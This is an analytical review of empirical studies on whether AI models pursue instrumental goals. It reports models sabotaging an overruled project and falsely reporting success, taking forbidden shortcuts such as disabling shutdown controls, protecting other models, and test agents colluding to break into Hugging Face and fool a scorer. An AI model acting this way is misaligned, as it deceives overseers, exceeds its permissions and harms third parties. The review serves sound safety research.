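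In scenarios from a University of California study, models acted to keep other models running (Fortune, 2026). The researchers suggest that the models may reproduce a human instinct to protect others, or have a general aversion to harming other agents. The instrumental convergence thesis does not predict this behavior, because saving another model usually doesn't help a model with its own task. The same cause could also explain some self-preservation, so the study makes imitation a more plausible explanation for it.

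One problem with replications on newer models is that the original scenarios are now famous. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on a prompting method, reports reruns of the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario. In the espionage scenario, every model refused to steal the files. In the blackmail scenario, some answers reached the length limit while the model seemed to be on its way to refusing. The paper calls for harder, less public scenarios.

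In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new cases of misalignment. In one scenario, a model works as a research agent on a project that will remove another model's ability to report on its own states. The agent has objected, but its superiors have overruled it. Across 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the project 19 times and concealed this 11 times, for example by replacing the training data with zeros and reporting success. Kimi K2.6 concealed an intervention once. The other ten models concealed none in 200 runs, though many openly blocked or changed the work without permission.

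Lynch and colleagues warn that they were searching for failures and adjusted the scenario against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates shouldn't be used to rank the models. Gemini remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It concealed its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. There were too few runs to tell whether the suspicion affected concealment. The experiment shows a model using deception as a means, but only to act on a specific objection to one project.

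### Changing only whether the shortcut is useful

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to separate usefulness from the other explanations. They gave ten models seven ordinary office jobs on a simulated computer system. In one job, a cloud service will slow down unless the model finds more credits. The model can cut consumption and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other jobs, the model can disable shutdown controls, use someone else's account or leave hidden notes for later sessions.

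Each job had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The state of the computer system afterwards, rather than a judge's reading of the model's words, determined whether the model had taken the shortcut. Models took it in 86 runs, or 5.1%. These are the counts for six of the versions, each out of 210 runs:

| Version of the job | Runs with the shortcut |
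|---|---|
| Forbidden, and the approved route works | 4 |
| The same, but success is critical | 4 |
| The rule is vague | 14 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, and the approved route is blocked | 37 |

The fall from 17 to 1 is the best evidence in any of these studies that usefulness itself influences what models do. If models took shortcuts out of habit, or because the tools were available, they would have taken the useless ones too. Blocking the approved route made a large difference, but telling the models that success was critical made none.

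Even then, models broke the rule in fewer than a fifth of runs. When the approved route to more credits was blocked, GLM-5.1 took them from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. In a small follow-up on the three worst jobs, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs with the approved route blocked. Reminding the models of the policy reduced this to 4, as did giving them an approved way to report being stuck.

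Role-play seems less of a problem here than in the blackmail scenario. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that a model suspected a test in only 11 transcripts, and the model did not take the shortcut in 10 of those. Models may have had suspicions they did not write down. The jobs were also short, the prompt supplied every goal, and breaking a rule carried no penalty beyond the violation itself.

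### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a detailed account. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote it after six days at OpenAI.

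The agents were taking a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. The test's creators estimate that they had accidentally made 30% to 40% of the tasks impossible to complete in the intended way. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

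About 95% of the 700 agents involved in the incident were copies of one research model, and almost all, if not all, had started with tasks from the same test. They also recruited one another, so they are not 700 independent cases. The incident shows many copies of a model sharing one goal, which is little evidence about whether agents with different goals tend to converge on the same behavior.

It is still serious evidence for the pursuit claim. Nobody asked the agents to attack a company, and the task instructions ruled out unintended methods. To get a passing score, the agents sought information, access to other computers and control over the records of their own behaviour. As in the earlier model of a bid for power, a plan that is unlikely to succeed can be worth trying when the status quo is poor. An agent whose task is impossible to complete honestly would otherwise fail, so it has almost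 nothing to lose. *Instrumental Choices* found the same pattern on a small scale when the approved route was blocked.

The agents' behavior gave less support to the prediction of self-preservation. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others. One agent, trying to recruit another, argued that the other had no score left to lose. That argument makes sense if survival is useful only while there is something left to achieve, but it does not explain why an agent with nothing to gain would help the rest. METR found that agents were generally inclined to help their peers, and an OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. Some agents may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

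In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot. A reader proposed that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that communication and concealment were useful for that. The two views are compatible, since the thesis predicts trouble from systems that try very hard.

The report contains no sign that the agents were seeking lasting control over anyone, and they focused less on Hugging Face when many runs ended and the attack failed to help with the scorer. But METR did not examine whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. It also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents made mistakes.

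### How the studies score

| Evidence | Many final goals | Same means across goals | Cost to the agent | Control for role-play | Control for instructions | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstrumentalEval, as used by Alparslan and colleagues | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly, through framing | Pursuit, but only in writing |
| Palisade's shutdown test and its follow-ups | No, one maths task | No | Only disobedience | No | Yes | Pursuit, for an assigned goal |
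| The 2025 blackmail test | A few, including none assigned | Partly | Not measured | No | Partly | Pursuit, if not imitation |
| The sabotage scenario of Lynch and colleagues | No | No | Only disobedience | Partly | Partly | Pursuit, for one objection |
| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Seven assigned jobs | Partly | Only disobedience | Mostly | Yes | Pursuit |
| The Hugging Face incident | No, one test | No | Some agents risked their runs | Real target, but during a test | Partly | Pursuit, with real harm |

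None of this evidence tests catastrophic pursuit, because no model had a realistic chance of permanent control over people. It is also little help in assessing the usefulness claim. In the experiments with tools, researchers built a situation where a particular means would help, then watched whether the model took it. These tests cannot show how often the goals that training produces would make that means worthwhile. The incident is a partial exception, since nobody at OpenAI had arranged for another company's systems to look useful to the agents.

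The first column would probably be the easiest to improve. Researchers could train otherwise identical models to pursue different goals, give them all the seven jobs from *Instrumental Choices*, and make every shortcut destroy a tenth of the work each model had done towards its own goal. If most of the models still took the shortcuts, the result would be much harder to explain with one prompt, one developer's training or one famous story.
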